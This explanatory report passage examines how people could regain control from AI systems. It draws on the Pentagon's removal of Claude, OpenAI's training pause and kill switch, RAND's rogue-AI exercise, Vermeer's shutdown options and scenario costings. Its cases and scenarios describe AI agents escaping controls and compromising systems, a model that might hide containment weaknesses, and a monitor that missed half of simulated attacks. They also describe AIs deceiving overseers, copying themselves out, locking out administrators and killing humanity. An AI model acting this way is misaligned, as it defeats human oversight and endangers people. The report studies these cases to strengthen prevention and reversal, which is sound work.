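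Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. His announcement, as Fortune (2026) quotes it, gave the department six months to phase them out, and the military used Claude in its strikes on Iran the next day. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

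In June the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In August the Turkish news site Harici reported that nearly 100 per cent of military systems had switched from Claude. That report seems to have been premature, because the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the figure at about 90 per cent on 10 September, though he said Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 October Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month late, and that nobody had explained the delay.

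Scientific American gives several reasons why removing Claude is slow. Staff have to take it out of each system separately, and any replacement has to pass security reviews before it handles classified data. Even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon "takes months and months and months", according to an expert the magazine interviewed. Operators also learn how a particular model tends to go wrong, and have to learn this again for a new one.

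Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But Palantir makes Maven, and Michael, who called the transition great, was defending his own department's decision. No independent measurement of the effect on military work seems to exist.

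The department replaced Claude with other AI, so the episode doesn't show how it would manage with none. We can get a rough idea from another of Sankar's claims, that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, while one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If the two weeks meant ten eight-hour days, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much. An army that lost all its AI would need those planners again, and Shanahan found them scarce in 2017.

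Michael acknowledged that relying on one model had been a mistake. Using several suppliers would make the next removal easier, but it would help much less in a joint defection.

The legal dispute continued after the removal. In August, a court ruled that the Pentagon could not ban Anthropic's models (Deutscher, 2026, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*). But the designation rested on two separate laws, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the other law. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

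### Stopping AI inside one company

AI developers can stop their own models much faster than customers can replace them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company has since cut off live internet access during frontier training. It also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

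That is good evidence that a company can stop AI on computers it controls, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. If staff took two days to notice that a model was misbehaving, the response time would be two days and 35 seconds, and any copy of itself that the model had sent elsewhere by then would keep running. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment to find weaknesses before a model exploits them, but a model that wanted to escape later would have a reason not to report what it found.

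The pause also caused little disruption for everybody else, since training and evaluation aren't services that customers use. Halting the models that hospitals and banks rely on would be just as easy technically, but ordering it would be a much harder decision.

A government order can also stop models quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Schenck, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, 2026). Few customers could have come to depend on the two models, because they had been out for only a few days when the order came and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

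The order caused more concern abroad. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) describes worries that Britain relies too heavily on American technology. Norland and Sudland could at least send engineers to data centres in their own countries. A country whose AI runs on foreign servers can block the connection, but it would need another government's help to reach the machines.

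### Losing the skill

Restoring a service by hand requires people who still know how to do it. The best-known evidence that AI can erode such skill comes from a study of colonoscopy doctors in Poland, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. The doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the study covered four centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths.

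The study looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. It covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). If patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, doctors missed them in about six more patients per hundred after AI was introduced. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were still 31 per cent lower.

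The review lists several objections. Nobody assigned the procedures to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed. The detection rate may also have changed with the season or been falling for reasons unrelated to AI. The periods were short, and all four centres were in one country. The review's search found no other study that directly measured whether doctors lose skill in this way.

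AI may also teach skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, though the study compared only six doctors. Wu cites a study of customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could remember and reuse. Software that marks a growth on a screen may teach an experienced doctor little and make it easier to stop searching. This difference between the tools could explain why the results differ, but no one has tested it across these jobs.

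Even if the Polish result is entirely due to AI, the doctors kept about four fifths of their earlier detection rate, which would be more than enough in an emergency. The greater danger is a job that nobody does without AI for ten years, and three-month studies can't show how much skill would remain after that. None of the three shares would reveal the loss either, since the Polish doctors performed every procedure themselves both before and after AI was introduced.

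### Seventy-two hours without AI

One proposal would require critical institutions to prove they can run safely for 72 hours without AI. In the version for chemical plants, each plant would define in advance what triggers a switch to manual operation, such as faulty sensor data or AI advice that conflicts with the operators' own instruments. The operators on shift could then turn the AI off without permission from a distant technical team. The plant would set a target, perhaps 30 minutes, for stabilising the process by hand, and would practise until it met the target. Afterwards the AI would return first as an adviser, while managers checked that people could still correctly disagree with it.

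Chemical plants already have separate safety systems that work without AI and shut equipment down if pressure rises too high or a fire starts. A plant can therefore usually stop safely, so the test is whether it can keep producing. Stopping safely isn't enough for a water company, because its customers need water every day.

The test would give far better evidence of whether staff can take over from the AI than an untested manual does. It would give a government figures it doesn't have now, including how long staff take to regain control, how many mistakes they make, and how many have ever worked with the AI off.

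But a plant could pass a three-day test and still be unable to get through a long recovery without AI. Suppose it employs 40 operators and needs 10 on duty at any time with AI, or 20 without it. With AI, each operator works an average of 42 hours a week. Without AI, each would have to work 12 hours a day, seven days a week. They could do that for 72 hours, but they would be exhausted long before the end of a 40-week recovery like the one imagined earlier. A plant could also pass by using up spare parts it could not replace.

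A drill at one institution is easier to cope with than losing AI everywhere, because a short-staffed hospital can send patients to the next hospital and its suppliers can still use AI to plan deliveries. A better test would withdraw AI from every hospital, water company and food depot in one region at once, for several weeks. It would cost much more and might harm patients, so a government would probably have to build up to it from shorter drills.

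### What stood in the way of repair

| | Share affected | Time to recover | What recovery depended on | What hindered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Under 1% of Windows machines | Most machines within a week | Technicians at keyboards and a known fix | Encrypted disks and a backlog of work |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Under 2% of Ukrainians, on a rough estimate | 1–6 hours for power, months for computers | Crews who could close breakers by hand | Wiped computers, damaged equipment and flooded call centres |
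| AI outages, 2025–26 | A third fewer operators releasing trading programs on the day of a long outage | About three days | The service coming back | Nothing deliberate |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | A contract worth under 0.03% of a year's budget | About seven months | Other AI models and security approvals | Technical and bureaucratic delays |

The first column doesn't predict the second, partly because the shares measure different things. The Pentagon took longest, even though it gave the order itself, its supplier, Anthropic, had offered to help, and Claude did nothing to prevent its own removal. Anthropic fought the ban in court, but Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that the company's chief executive promised to work towards a smooth transition.

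These cases therefore provide evidence about endurance and skill but almost none about access to the machines. The CrowdStrike technicians could walk up to the computers and work on them without resistance. The Ukrainian attackers came closest to resisting, but they had no one at the substations to turn the crews away.

The cases also leave out an opponent that undoes repairs. Suppose technicians could fix 1.2 million of CrowdStrike's 8.5 million crashed machines every day. They would finish in about a week. If something crashed a fifth of the repaired machines again each day, progress would stop once the daily losses equalled the daily repairs, which happens at

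1.2 million / 0.2 = 6 million machines.

The technicians could work for years and never have more than about 70 per cent of the machines running. They would have to find and stop whatever was causing the new crashes. If it ran in a data centre guarded by armed drones, knowing how to delete files would not help them get inside.

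## What scenarios, exercises and shutdown studies found

No AI has yet kept undoing people's repairs during a real outage, so researchers have studied imagined cases. They have given officials a fictional crisis to manage, compared ways of stopping an AI that has spread around the world, and written stories in which people lose. Each study's designers decide what the AI controls at the start, so a bad ending may only reflect that decision. Players' choices, and what they discover they don't know, are better evidence than the ending.

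### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

In 2025 RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, with different players each time. Players spent two hours in the role of the senior officials who advise an American president in a national security crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

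The players first learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody could tell the players who was responsible, and in every session they tried to work it out because their response depended on it. If China had done it, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks, and a government can't easily work closely with China while mobilising against it.

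The second half of the exercise was set a week later. Players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted. Smith and colleagues give no rate of spread, but if the number of machines the agents controlled had doubled every two days, it would have grown about 11-fold in that week.

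Players wanted some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was: stronger defences around infrastructure and military command, isolation of data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plans for neutralising dangerous robots and vehicles. As argued earlier, a shutdown is worth doing when *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of a real defection, *L* the harm from leaving AI in control and *C* the harm from the shutdown. *C* is very high for switching off every networked machine in the country but low for isolating one data centre, so a government can justify isolating one while *p* is still small.

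Players in every session wanted to switch off infected machines but doubted that the government could do so. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, or how to stop some without stopping all of them. They would have needed help from the companies that build and run the machines, some of them abroad. Lacking a better guide, they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which names industries rather than machines. Dependence on the machines also slowed the players, who expected emergency measures to do serious economic damage but couldn't estimate how much. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

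Smith and colleagues decided in advance to hide the attacker's identity and to let the agents spread through infrastructure before anyone identified them. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then, but their view follows largely from this set-up. The exercise ended with the players' recommendations and did not test them.

The players' ignorance is more informative. Some had held the kind of post they were playing, and they said that the United States had neither planned for such a shutdown nor built the means to carry one out. AI's control of machines mattered most here, but knowing what share of machines AI could operate would have helped the players very little. An official who knew that the share was 30 per cent would still need to know where those machines were, who owned them and how to turn them off. This evidence comes from only four sessions. Girven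 reports that RAND has run 52 sessions across nine AI crisis scenarios, which might show whether the same gaps keep appearing.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, also examined what a government could do in the situation the players had reached by the second half. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) assumes an AI that threatens catastrophe, has spread or soon will spread around the world, and can affect both computers and physical systems. The AI can also survive without human maintainers, one of the conditions for extinction in Vermeer's earlier RAND report. He asks what the United States could do alone, at short notice, with worldwide effect.

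One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Ordinary buildings provide some shielding, and Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much equipment would fail without trying it. He roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land might take 150 explosions. People would probably lose electricity and communications even if the AI's computers survived, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

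Another option is to shut down the internet. This could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but it wouldn't remove the AI from computers it had already reached. The internet also has so many alternative routes, many of them private, that Vermeer considers complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available. People would lose services they depend on and have to hunt for the AI without the internet.

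Vermeer thinks using other AI against a rogue AI might be more likely to work than the other options, although the idea remains speculative. Some programs could compete with the rogue AI for computing power, while others could find and delete it. But a tightly controlled program might lose to an opponent without such limits, and a freer one might itself escape control. People could give their programs whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge for computers. A joint defection might remove this advantage, because if the systems running the data centres had defected, people might have nowhere safe to run their programs. Programs built from the same models as the defecting systems might also join the defection.

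The inequality *pL* > *C* ignored the possibility that a shutdown fails. If *s* is the probability that it works, it is worth doing only when

*psL* > *C*.

Suppose people are certain that a defection has happened, and a measure would do half as much harm as a lasting takeover. They should use it only if it has a better than even chance of working. The nuclear option would do enormous harm, and nobody knows how likely it is to work.

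Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer effective solutions and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on plans agreed beforehand. His premises explain much of this pessimism. He leaves out cutting power to data centres and separating networks because their effects are local, and strikes on power stations because they would be hard to extend worldwide. Norland's engineers would try those measures on the first afternoon. The paper therefore gives good reason to doubt that people could defeat an AI that is already everywhere and needs no maintenance, but its conclusions apply much less to a joint defection by systems that run on known servers and still need repair crews.

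### The off switches companies are building

Companies are working on the earlier stage, when they still know where the AI is running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful systems have no single off switch because they run across many computers. OpenAI changed its procedures after AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One AI now watches the written reasoning of others and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

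Under this rule, OpenAI staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to stop the system, whereas RAND's players wanted to know who was responsible before they chose a response. OpenAI can accept such a rule because pausing one job does it little harm. Managers of a hospital or an electricity grid would need a very good fallback before they could do the same.

The rule also depends on the monitor detecting something. In a report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic described 40 simulated attacks that its monitoring system examined ten times each. According to Axios, the system missed half of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time, so it must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times. A monitor might get only one attempt at catching a real defection, and on a single attempt this system would have caught on average between 23 and 47 per cent of the attacks.

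Another proposal would let people shut down machines they can no longer reach. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, suggested building AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If people let the licences lapse, a data centre would stop even if armed drones were guarding it. But countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip, and designers would have to make it resist determined attempts to bypass it. It also wouldn't stop an AI that could make its own chips.

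### Putting a price on losing control

Written scenarios cover a wider range of situations than any exercise, but most are too vague to compare. Stix and colleagues found 40 about loss of control but could price only the 12 mentioned earlier. Eight of these were bounded, or containable, and the four strict ones all ended in human extinction. Each scenario's score for both severity and persistence was

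100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

| Scenario | Estimated damage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks into financial systems and steals money | $3 billion | 64 |
| Security AI locks people out of American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down an economy of AI-run companies | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The logarithm gives very different outcomes similar scores. The shutdown in the third row causes about 3 per cent as much damage as extinction but scores 90 out of 100.

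That shutdown comes from a story by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell about a "production web" of automated companies, the clearest case in which work share is decisive. People can still stop the companies if they agree on when and how, but they then face decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In the worst ending, they die before they organise a defence. To estimate the cost of the better ending, Stix and colleagues took the fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression, about 15 per cent, and applied it to one year of today's output. They accept that this is probably far too low. If the loss continued at that rate for twenty years, the total would be $334 trillion. The one-year estimate therefore leaves out most of the duration, which a measure of persistence should capture.

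In the infrastructure scenario, by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, a security program starts to treat human delays as a risk and locks administrators out. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI survives in backups and recovery is slow. This AI has no weapons and probably does little of the country's work, but it controls access to computers that everybody else needs. Stix and colleagues estimated the damage by imagining that hurricanes such as Maria, which devastated Puerto Rico in 2017, had hit the whole United States. That may be a fair guide to the initial damage, but it doesn't account for an AI that stays in the backups and interferes with repairs.

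Stix and colleagues set aside disempowerment, in which people may survive but lose their say, as too uncertain. When the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity, they treated the outcome as extinction because he thought extinction was its most likely form. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a definition better suited to the question of reversal, counting a risk as existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, whether or not anyone dies.

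### Research first, weapons later

One of the four extinction stories is the race ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over research work first. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, relies on the model Agent-4 for most of its AI research. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and in October a committee of company and government leaders must decide whether to slow down.

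In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. Officials come to rely on the successor's advice. In 2028 the successor spreads through the economy and directs the construction of robots and factories. Competition with China gives the government a reason to let it into the military as well. In mid-2030 it kills most people with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

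AI thus takes over research and political advice before factories and weapons. But the story splits into its two endings at the October vote, and in the other ending the leaders slow down and people keep control. This suggests that Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the decisive mistake comes when AI does most of one company's research but has few robots and no army. The killing begins more than two and a half years after the vote, a longer gap than the year or so that Christiano guessed.

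Just after the vote, people could probably still have walked into the data centres and switched Agent-4 off. They don't, because they think it is obeying them. Its successor spends the next two years acquiring the machines and weapons that would make a later attempt fail. AI's role in research and the officials' trust explain why nobody acts in time, while AI's share of machines and weapons determines how long acting would still have worked. The story can't show that events would happen in this order. Kokotajlo had already argued that the point of no return might come before economic growth revealed it, and he and his colleagues wrote a story in which it does.

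In Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen's 2024 scenario, which Stix and colleagues quote, an AI escapes before anyone has deployed it. It takes control of the data centre where it is being trained, deceives its overseers and copies itself elsewhere. It then helps terrorist groups release biological weapons. When it escapes, it does almost none of the world's work, runs no factories and commands no weapons, so a government watching all three shares would get no warning. The control that matters most is over the security of one data centre and, later, over human helpers. This follows from Barnett and Gillen's assumption that the AI is capable enough to escape and persuade people without first being given wider powers.

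Stix and colleagues count the result as bounded, with damage of $14.4 trillion, because they matched it to the cost of Covid-19. This comparison is not evidence that people would regain control, because the coronavirus, unlike a defecting AI, could not plan to obstruct the people developing a vaccine.

### Which shares the Playbook's limits would restrain

To make such outcomes less likely, Stix and colleagues propose limiting an AI's deployment context, affordances and permissions. Its deployment context is the job it does and where it does it. Its affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Its permissions are what its operators authorise it to do with those means. For example, an AI might have access to a social media site but only have permission to read posts.

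Limiting where AI is deployed can restrain any of the three shares. Keeping AI out of military targeting reduces its coercive share, and keeping it out of water plants reduces its physical share. Both limits also keep people in practice, which protects their ability to take the work back from AI. Stix and colleagues would treat AI research as a high-stakes setting too. Keeping AI out of AI research would barely change its share of the economy's work, but it would have removed the step that the *AI 2027* scenario depends on.

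Limits on affordances mainly restrain the physical share, because AI can't operate a pump that isn't connected to it. They also matter most before deployment. For example, after its pause in 2026, OpenAI decided to cut off live internet access during frontier training. The AI that Barnett and Gillen describe would have found it much harder to escape under such a rule, provided the rule held.

Permissions limit the coercive share only if AI can't bypass them, as would be the case with the officer's key on the imaginary air force's drones. A software setting that the AI could change wouldn't limit it.

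Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to erode all these limits. They think society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has enough ability and access that a trigger, such as misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction, could cause a loss of control. Unless the chance of a trigger is zero, they argue, every deployment is a gamble. A chance of 2 per cent a year, for example, would compound to about 64 per cent over fifty years.

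But a country could be vulnerable to a defection without having reached the decisive threshold, because it might still have the soldiers, supplies and trained staff to reverse one. An ordinary malfunction would be easier to repair than a defection, because a broken system doesn't resist. The chance of a trigger therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that reversal would fail. Drills and manual controls can reduce the chance of failure, even if nobody can bring the chance of a trigger to zero.
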